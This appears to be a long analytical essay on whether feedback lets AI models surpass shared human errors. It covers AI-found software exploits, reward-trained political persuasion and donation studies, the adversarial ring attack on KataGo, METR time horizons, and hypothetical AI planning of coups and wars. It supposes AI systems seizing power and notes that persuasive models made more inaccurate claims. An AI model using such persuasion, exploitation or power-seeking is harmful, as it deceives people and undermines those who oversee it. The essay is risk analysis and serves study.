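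The way the errors were found is more encouraging for the feedback reply. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI to help find mistakes that human reviewers had missed. When a capable model disagrees with an answer key, someone can rework the problem or run the program to find out which is wrong. So people can repair faulty tests when they have something more reliable to check them against. They can't do this in the hospital example until someone discovers how long the drugs are dangerous together.

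### The fourth premise

The fourth premise of the cap argument is that nothing else in training corrects the errors people share. Mythos Preview's findings are strong evidence against the argument's conclusion but weaker evidence against this premise, because crashes corrected the model's guesses while it was working, after training. Even if the model had learned every assumption human reviewers make during training, it could still have discovered by running the program that one was false.

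Crashes may also have corrected errors during training. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is compatible with the model having practiced ordinary programming and been rewarded for code that worked. If that practice taught it to question assumptions about security, the feedback reply would also apply to skills that developers never trained directly. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

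Finding these bugs also doesn't require great originality. Carlini and colleagues say that the model used well-understood techniques, even when the flaws and the ways it combined them were new. They add that most human attackers don't invent techniques either. So a model can exceed people at this skill by applying what people already know to far more code and testing its guesses.

### What attackers need

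Attackers can mostly do without the abilities for which the signal is weak, such as judging whether a program meets its users' real needs or ranking thousands of flaws correctly. One exploitable flaw may be enough, and they can often test it by attacking their own copy of the software. A false alarm uses a little of their computing time, but it takes up a maintainer's afternoon.

Defenders depend much more on human judgement, because they have to decide which reports are real, which matter most, and how to repair a program without breaking it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Many of the unfixed flaws were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs, but attackers can exploit a flaw before that period ends.

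Attackers can also use flaws that are already public, because many computers run old versions of software. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, another operating system. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. In a test on Firefox's code, it turned known crashes into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. Help Net Security points out that this test left out several of the browser's normal protections and that nobody had independently replicated it.

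A crash can reveal a flaw to an attacker, but a well-designed system may still prevent them from exploiting it. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that could be triggered from another computer, but it couldn't turn any of them into a successful remote attack. Mozilla similarly saw many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox fail because of a change it had made to the browser's design.

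Unfamiliar software may be another obstacle. Schneier and Lie expect models to do worse on industrial control systems and medical devices, which resemble their training data less than browsers do. This is a prediction, not a measurement. It would be reassuring if correct, since attacks on power grids and hospitals are among the most dangerous, but Schneier and Lie warn that an attacker who already understands such a system could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

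Some attackers get in by deceiving people instead. At one bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer.

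## Persuasion: when other people's misconceptions are the subject matter

In persuasion, other people's mistakes are part of the subject. A fraudster who phones a bank needs to know what the clerk believes, whether or not it is true. It is a mistake to think that vaccines cause autism, but a persuader who knows that many parents in a town think so has correct knowledge about those parents, and can use it to reassure them or to frighten them further.

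Human text is good evidence of what people believe, because people write down their opinions, defend them and sometimes explain what changed their minds. GPT-3's false answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck was a fair guide to what people say about broken mirrors. So learning shared misconceptions from text, which the cap argument treats as a limit, should teach a model more about its audience, or at least about the people who write a lot.

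A model still has to keep what people believe separate from what is true, and older models were bad at this. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told fifteen models that someone held a false belief, then asked whether that person held it. The models answered correctly 80.7% of the time when the person was someone other than the user, but only 54.4% of the time when it was the user. GPT-4o, for example, could not answer whether a user who had just professed a belief about knuckle-cracking and arthritis believed it. These were failures of comprehension in models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well current models understand an audience.

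### Mistaken theories of persuasion

The shared errors that would hurt a persuader are false beliefs about what changes people's minds. Advertisers, campaigners and researchers have written a great deal about this, and a model that learns from them will learn their mistakes too.

There is good evidence that professionals are poor judges of persuasion. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well campaign professionals and members of the public could predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance.

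Marketers did no better than chance at guessing which television advertisements sold more, according to Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues' *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*. *How's Your Judgement?* (Hartnett and Kennedy, 2017) describes the sample as about 700 decision-makers from a global consumer goods company and its agencies, who made around 2,200 predictions.

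But poor judgement is not necessarily correlated error, and averaging sometimes helps. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* reports that people with some expertise in advertising picked the more effective of two advertisements 55% of the time, and that combining judgements made them substantially more accurate. (The measure of effectiveness was whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, which is only loosely related to persuasion.)

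*Politicizing mask-wearing* provides a clearer example of a shared error. In the study, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged people to wear masks. The academics and practitioners made better forecasts than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated how well the messages would work.

### Rewarding opinions or rewarding results

Developers can correct errors about what persuades people if they reward a model for the right thing. They could ask raters which of two messages is more persuasive and use the answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts how good an answer is. But the reward model would then learn any mistaken beliefs behind the raters' preferences, such as that a moving story always beats statistics.

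The other option is to show each message to a randomly chosen group and record what people do, so that nobody's theory about stories affects the data. The reward model then learns to predict that behaviour.

Asking people how persuasive a message is can give a different answer from measuring its effect on them. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a standard one. But when the researchers measured intentions to follow health advice, none of the four messages they chose consistently beat the standard message across three studies. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that, in earlier research, people often liked the messages that persuaded them, but making a message more likeable didn't necessarily make it change their minds.

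Meta has used behaviour as a reward on a large scale. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs of old Facebook advertisements that differed only in their wording, treating the version with more clicks per view as the better one. They then used the reward model to train a language model that suggests wording to advertisers. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained to imitate selected examples (for example, 3.2 clicks per 100 views instead of 3).

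This is a modest gain, but it comes from ordinary Facebook users who didn't know they were in an experiment. Clicks are a limited signal, since advertisers want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases were too rare to give a clear result.

Results of this kind are much noisier than a proof check. If a reader ignores an appeal for money, the appeal may still have been the best one possible. Suppose 4% of readers donate after one appeal and 6% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needs about 1,900 readers for each appeal. If only 4.5% donate after the better appeal, the experimenter needs about 25,500 for each. Companies with millions of users can easily run such tests, but few other persuaders can.

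### What training for persuasion added

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with feedback as ways of training models to change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

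The researchers tried two ways of making the models more persuasive:

- **Imitation:** they trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points to the effect, which could easily be chance.
- **Feedback:** they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for open models.

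Feedback raised the effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

This experiment tests the feedback reply almost directly and supports it. Copying successful persuaders added almost nothing, while information about what had changed people's minds helped. However, the reward model only chose among responses the language model could already write, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback can teach a model new ways to persuade.

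The same experiments also corrected some researchers' theories. Models told to use moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to give facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than the plain instruction did. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many had feared would make AI especially persuasive, added less than half a point on average. These techniques may still work when people use them, since a model has no personal life to draw on when it tells a personal story.

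#### What happened to accuracy

In fact-checks, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the open models. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

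The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of whatever made the models persuasive, such as packing in more claims.

As a corrective signal, opinion change can therefore show that an argument didn't work, but not that it was false. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others. David Rand, a senior author of the research, thinks they probably reproduced patterns in their training text. If he is right, the chatbots had learned people's errors about politics and still changed voters' minds.

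### Debaters, canvassers and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more persuasive than skilled people, which those experiments had not done. It had 6,923 people in Britain hold text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. In the first three of the four experiments, the conversations were about ten policy questions, and the AI models used the facts-and-evidence approach that had worked best in 2025. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions, compared with an AI chat about a non-political topic.

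| Human persuaders | Opinion shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then did 1 point better, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

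These results are impressive, but the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The results therefore don't show that the models had discovered anything about persuasion that the debaters didn't know. Similarly, a model can find old software bugs by applying known techniques to far more code.

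Slowing down the AI may also have handicapped it in other ways. The rules handicapped the people too, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Text also suits a model better than it suits a canvasser who is used to talking to people in person.

#### Real money

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the donor money, although here it could cost them at most £1.

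#### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people who had discussed policy five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers after about four and a half months.

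The AI kept a lead of 1.5 points but had lost most of its initial gain. Earlier studies followed up sooner, so they found more of the effect remaining. The 2025 experiments in Britain found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month.

#### Another comparison with people

In a later University of Cambridge study, reported in Metro's *Onderzoek* (2026), two groups discussed immigration with an AI, a third watched a persuasive video by a person, and a fourth watched a neutral video. The AI conversations and the persuasive video both changed opinions, with no significant difference between them.

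This suggests that the size of AI's lead depends on which human method it competes with. It is consistent with the result for debaters, because a prepared video can deliver a lot of information without anyone having to type it. A campaign can also show one video to millions of people, but each of them has to choose to talk to a chatbot.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Training a model to change opinions might not make it better at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

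The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A mixture of all the techniques, including asking people to plan when and how they would act, got the most signatures.

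The lack of correlation is less certain than it looks, because the strategies in the second experiment differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect. But in the study, changes in opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A model rewarded for survey answers would learn to persuade people who don't already support the cause, and one rewarded for signatures would learn to get supporters to act. Someone who chose the wrong reward could train the wrong skill even with thousands of accurate measurements.

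### Would it work outside an experiment?

Most participants in these studies were paid to have a conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. People outside a survey can leave the conversation, and few want to spend 14 minutes having their views on housing policy challenged.

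In the voter experiments, about one person in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention. But as Rand points out, an intention isn't a vote, and this is a strong objection to the idea that chatbots will soon decide elections. An opponent's chatbots could also cancel out some of the effect.

This objection is weaker for the kinds of persuasion that matter most for catastrophe. An employee who already uses an AI model at work doesn't have to be paid to listen to it, and the effect doesn't have to last for months if the aim is to get someone to share a password that afternoon. But none of these experiments tested whether a model could persuade people to do something that might get them fired, and persuading them to give a pound to charity is a poor guide to whether it could.

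#### Will people learn to distrust AI?

AI's advantage might shrink if people came to distrust it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with an AI, some read a short warning that developers or users can instruct models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much the conversation changed their opinions, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI.

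This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but half the effect survived even though people had read the warning minutes earlier. The warning's benefit might fade over time, or people might stop noticing it, as they do with cookie warnings, and a model that pretends to be human won't come with a warning at all.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect people from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or change it, so they saw little point in arguing back.

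Tomaino's topics included the best time of day to exercise, on which few people have strong views. The two results are still compatible, because Orchinik and Rand warned people that an AI might be trying to influence them, whereas Tomaino's participants knew only that they were dealing with an AI.

People also seem to be bad at noticing when a persuader is wrong. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Audiences may learn to resist persuasion in general, but there is little sign that they can resist only the false claims.

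### How much of persuasion can feedback reach?

Persuasion comes with verifiable feedback only when the goal is clicks, small donations, signatures or immediate changes of opinion among ordinary people. Even then, the feedback is verifiable only in a loose sense, because it is an average over many people, and no procedure can accept or reject a single message the way a proof checker can accept or reject a proof.

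Lasting belief is harder to use as a reward, since measuring what people think after ten months takes ten months. The follow-up with 2,782 people showed that an effect remained, but the estimate ranged from 0.4 to 3.3 points. That is too imprecise to show which of two similar arguments people will remember.

Feedback on persuasion is scarcest when the audience is senior officials or experts. A model can't try 1,900 versions of an argument on a finance minister, and a minister who notices the first attempt will be on guard against the next. Experts can also approve of a proposal for the wrong reasons, which is also a problem when people judge AI research. A model might apply what it learned from persuading the public, but the findings on petitions are a reason for caution. Even the same people responded to different methods depending on whether the aim was to change their opinion or get them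 to act.

Fraud is an awkward exception. A criminal who gets a password from an employee can test it, and the result is nearly as clear as a program crash. The criminal can approach thousands of employees at different companies and needs only one to agree. Failed attempts may alert the victims, but they also provide feedback that an honest researcher would struggle to get permission to collect.

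## Planning: from Go to plans that can be tried only once

Planning means choosing actions for their consequences, so a planner can correct its mistakes only if it finds out how its plans turned out. A player of the board game Go always finds out, because every game ends in a win or a loss. Real-world plans usually give slower and less clear results, and someone who wants to win a war or seize power may get only one attempt.

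### AlphaGo Zero

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 started by learning to predict human moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which never saw a human game. DeepMind gave it little more than the rules, and it began by playing at random. It then improved by repeating this cycle:

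1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue.
2. The search usually settles on a better move than the network's first choice.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates are closer to the actual result.

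After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This tests the cap argument very directly, because the two programs differed mainly in whether they learned from people or from results.

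Starting with human games doesn't necessarily hold a program back, though. Another version, AlphaGo Master, began with human games, then learned from results, and beat top professionals 60 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so we can't tell how much of this gap came from the human games.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and for a while it favoured one of them. Later it favoured new variations that no professional had known.

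#### Did professionals share mistakes?

The new variations suggest that professionals had been making some of the same mistakes, and their later games support this. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

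Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. Professionals also improved on moves that differed from KataGo's top choice, and on moves after the twentieth, by which point almost every game is new. It seems they could have played better all along, but they shared habits that their rivals didn't exploit.

This is good evidence of correlated error, though not proof. KataGo was trained much like the programs that professionals were studying, so it may overrate the professionals' newer style. AlphaGo also can't explain every change in how professionals play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games. This measure of style began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, and peaked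 between 2016 and 2019.

### The attacks on KataGo

Training a program by having it play a game against itself can produce correlated errors, even though no human belief affects who wins. Programs trained this way shared a serious blind spot.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. It practised on weak early versions of KataGo and then on stronger ones.

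The first attacker exploited a technicality in the scoring rules that computers use, which count some stones that human players would agree to remove. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when the attacker was ahead under those rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which found a much more interesting weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

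This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when the researchers let KataGo run ten million search steps before each move, which can take more than an hour even on an expensive home computer.

The attacker was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat. It won because KataGo evaluated the ring incorrectly. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the stones.

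People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the trick against four more strong programs. These programs all made a mistake that a beginner can easily learn to avoid, and none of them needed a human misconception to learn it.

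#### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games in positions that contained rings. KataGo soon learned to defeat the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often the repaired program lost when it took 65,536 search steps per move.

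| Repair | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, in KataGo's version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other | 42% |
| A network of a different type, called a vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs did help. Defending against an attacker that had stopped learning took little computing power, and the program that had been through nine rounds was harder to beat. One new attacker won 81% of games against that program when the program took 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it took 4,096. Still, the researchers could always train an attacker that succeeded, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

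Most of the attackers found another kind of ring. A person can defend against all these rings in the same way, but the programs didn't generalise from one to the next. One attacker found a separate mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself always meets an opponent that misjudges rings the same way, so neither side learns to exploit the mistake.

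Defenses have improved somewhat since then. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network that mixes two types of layer defends better against the ring attack, but resisting a known attacker is much easier than resisting a newly trained one. KataGo moved to transformer networks in August and September 2026. Its developers describe them as stronger than all its earlier networks, but neither great strength nor a transformer was enough to protect the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested.

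#### A perfect signal with gaps

Go's rules determine a winner in every possible game, so in principle the training signal covers every game, but it corrected only the kinds of mistake that came up in training. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and KataGo's public training run has produced about 106 million games since 2020. Nearly every position is therefore new to the program, which has to evaluate it by its similarity to positions from training. This usually works extremely well, but it failed for rings of stones.

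Such gaps matter much more against an opponent. A type of position that turns up in one ordinary game in a million will turn up in most games against someone who knows how to steer towards it. So a planner that nearly always succeeds in training could still lose nearly every time to a determined enemy.

### Long computer tasks

Outside games, the closest thing to a win or a loss is the result of a computer task that a program can score. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on such tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's method, explains that a task's length is an average of the times taken by the people who succeeded. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing.

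The time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

The recent numbers also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this dependence grows as models complete more of the available tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is far smaller than the improvement since 2019.

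These results are strong evidence that models can carry out long plans when they can check their progress. A programming task that takes a person 16 hours requires many decisions, and one early mistake can spoil the work that follows. A model that completes half of such tasks must be avoiding most mistakes or recovering from them.

A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails at about half of tasks that long, so it can't be trusted with 16 hours of work. Assuming for simplicity that it is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task, it would have a 90% chance of completing a task of about 2.4 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of completing one of 160 hours, or roughly a month's work.

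The horizons are also weak evidence of how well models do work that nobody can score automatically. Before a task can be included, someone has to define success and write a way to check it. On these tasks, a model can often test its work and try again, and a failed attempt does no harm. Someone who wants to reform a country's pension system has to decide what success would mean, wait years for the results and live with the damage if the reform fails.

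Even in programming, work that passes a test can still be poor. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions. This summary is secondhand and deserves less weight than METR's own figures, but it fits what OpenAI's engineers found when they examined the tests. Models' good habits on scored work may carry over to unscored work, but a time horizon doesn't measure whether they do.

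### Forecasts

Plans in the real world depend on forecasts, such as whether a rival will accept a deal. The outcome eventually shows whether a forecast was right, which provides a corrective signal even if every expert was wrong. But the outcome can come too late to help, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is.

A common measure called the Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64.

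Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first is better, but an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 660 independent questions.

Developers don't always have to wait for those answers, because they can ask a model about past events whose outcomes aren't in its training text. A model could get thousands of results in an afternoon this way, which makes forecasting much better suited to training than it would be if developers had to wait for every answer.

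However, questions about the world are rarely independent. Many may depend on the same election, war or recession, so a forecaster who is lucky on one will tend to be lucky on the others. If this luck has a correlation of just 0.05 between questions, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than 20 independent ones, so a model trained on thousands of results from one unusual year may learn mostly about that year.

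Asking several models doesn't help much either. If three equally good models have errors as strongly correlated as those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging those of about 1.1 to 1.2 independent forecasters. Polling open models on future events produced no consistent gain.

Planners also need forecasts that nobody can fully score. A government choosing between sanctions and negotiation needs to know what would happen under each, but it will see the results of only the one it chooses. If it imposes sanctions and the crisis gets worse, it can't be sure whether negotiation would have gone better or worse. Past cases help, but governments tend to impose sanctions in different situations from those in which they negotiate, so simply comparing the results can mislead.

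Feedback can therefore correct errors about frequent, short-term events much better than errors about rare or far-off ones. A model might become excellent at predicting next month's votes in parliament and still repeat its sources' mistakes about what would happen if parliament lost control of the army.

### Plans with only one attempt

Wars, major political strategies and attempts to seize power offer the weakest signal. Historical records show the outcomes of many of them, so a model has more to learn from than opinions. But the cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. Someone planning a coup today can read about dozens of earlier ones, but most of those happened before mobile phones, and in many of them the plotters could take control of the news by occupying one radio station.

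Three arguments are often relevant to whether an AI could succeed at such a plan. One is that long plans usually fail, another is that shared misconceptions don't matter in a contest, and the third is that a planner can practise in simulation.

#### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If failures are independent and nobody can repair them, the whole plan has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of success. With thirty steps, the chance falls to about 4%. On this view, a model must be extremely reliable before a long plan is worth trying.

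But planners usually watch what happens and respond. Suppose the planner gets one more try, also with a 90% chance, whenever it notices a failure in time:

| Failures noticed in time | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 35% |
| half | 94.5% | 57% |
| nine in ten | 98.1% | 83% |
| all | 99% | 90% |

The outcome depends heavily on how quickly failures are noticed. A programmer sees a crash at once, but an official who has decided to betray a plot will try to hide the betrayal. In KataGo's games against the attacker, its estimate often fell only when it could no longer save the ring. Some steps also can't be repeated even if the failure is obvious. For example, an army that attacks in the wrong place loses the advantage of surprise.

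Multiplying the steps' chances of success can be too pessimistic when the steps could all fail because of the same misconception. Suppose all ten steps depend on a single belief, such as that soldiers will obey the plotters, and nothing else can go wrong. If the belief has a 90% chance of being true, the plan has a 90% chance of success rather than 35%. But retrying doesn't help when the belief is false, because every new attempt depends on it too. If failures were independent and the planner always noticed them, two retries per step would raise the plan's chance of success to 99%, but with the single belief it stays at 90%.

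The 90% is also only an estimate. If most people who have written about the army misunderstand why soldiers obey, a model that learned from their writing may be confident in a belief that is almost certainly false. The soldiers' behavior would reveal the error only on the day of the coup, when it is too late to change the plan.

Even if each planner gets only one attempt, there may be many planners. If a hundred groups independently try plans that each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. Correlated error would make this less likely, because groups that rely on the same false belief will tend to fail together.

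#### Misconceptions the opponent shares

In a contest, a mistake may not be a disadvantage if the other side makes it too. Before AlphaGo, professionals could win titles with moves that programs now rate as poor, because their rivals played similar ones. An AI that shared every human misconception about war might likewise beat a human general by reacting faster and making fewer slips. The small chess models beat the players they had learned from in a similar way.

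This is a strong reply to the cap argument, which concerns a model's absolute performance, because a model can win a contest by performing only slightly better than its opponent. But the reply works best when a mistake does harm only if the opponent exploits it. If two generals both wrongly believe that their troops can cross a river in March, the one who tries may lose an army to the flood.

Shared errors can also help one side more than the other. Someone who wants to seize power has to change how a country is run, while the government usually only needs the plan to fail. Suppose the plotters and the government both believe that whoever holds the broadcasting centre controls the country, when in fact most people now get their news elsewhere. The plotters capture the building, but officials keep following the government's orders.

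A planner also can't count on every opponent to share its errors. The program that beat KataGo was generally weak at Go, but it didn't share KataGo's mistake about rings. Defenders may therefore be able to find an AI planner's blind spots without being better planners themselves.

The attackers had a large advantage, however, because they could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo. A company could test its own model this way before releasing it, but a government might have no copy of a model that someone else was using against it. Political strategies are also much harder to test than Go moves, so both sides might miss many of the blind spots.

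#### Practice in simulation

A planner that gets only one attempt in the real world could still practice millions of times in a simulation. This works for Go because the program's rules are the real rules. Even in Go, small details of the rules matter. The trick of making KataGo pass early worked under computer scoring, but would have failed if the players had counted the board as people normally do.

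A simulated war contains many more assumptions, and people have to supply them. Suppose the designers believe that a city will surrender after a week of bombing, when bombing actually makes its people more determined to resist. A model that fights a million simulated wars will learn to bomb cities. More practice will only make it more confident, because the simulation rewards the mistake every time instead of correcting it.

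Other parts of a simulation can be very accurate. Engineers have measured how much fuel a truck uses and how far a missile can fly, so a model could learn lessons about supplies and timing that a human planner had missed. The designers can also vary the assumptions they doubt, then reward plans that work under many of them. This is sensible, but it can't do much about a misconception that everyone shares, because nobody will think to vary it.

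Designers could also have language models play the soldiers, officials and voters. These characters' opinions might be quite realistic, since the models learned from what people write, but their behaviour in a crisis would be harder to trust. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and refusing an order is a much bigger decision than signing a petition.

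#### How much reassurance does this offer?

The cap argument is stronger here than for any other skill named in the feedback reply. People who write about power struggles often rely on the same few famous cases, so they are likely to share some mistakes. Results that could correct those mistakes are rare and hard to interpret, and simulations can repeat the mistakes. We should therefore expect a model to stay closer to the level of well-informed people in political judgement than in programming.

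*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* offers a reason to expect some advantage anyway. Deep Blue, a chess computer, played far better than its programmers by considering possible continuations, as they did, but faster and more accurately. A model could similarly avoid many careless mistakes by comparing more political plans than any group of advisers and finding more of the contradictions in them. But Deep Blue could calculate exactly what each move would do to the board, while a planner that is wrong about how people will react can be wrong about every step, even if it plans twenty steps ahead.

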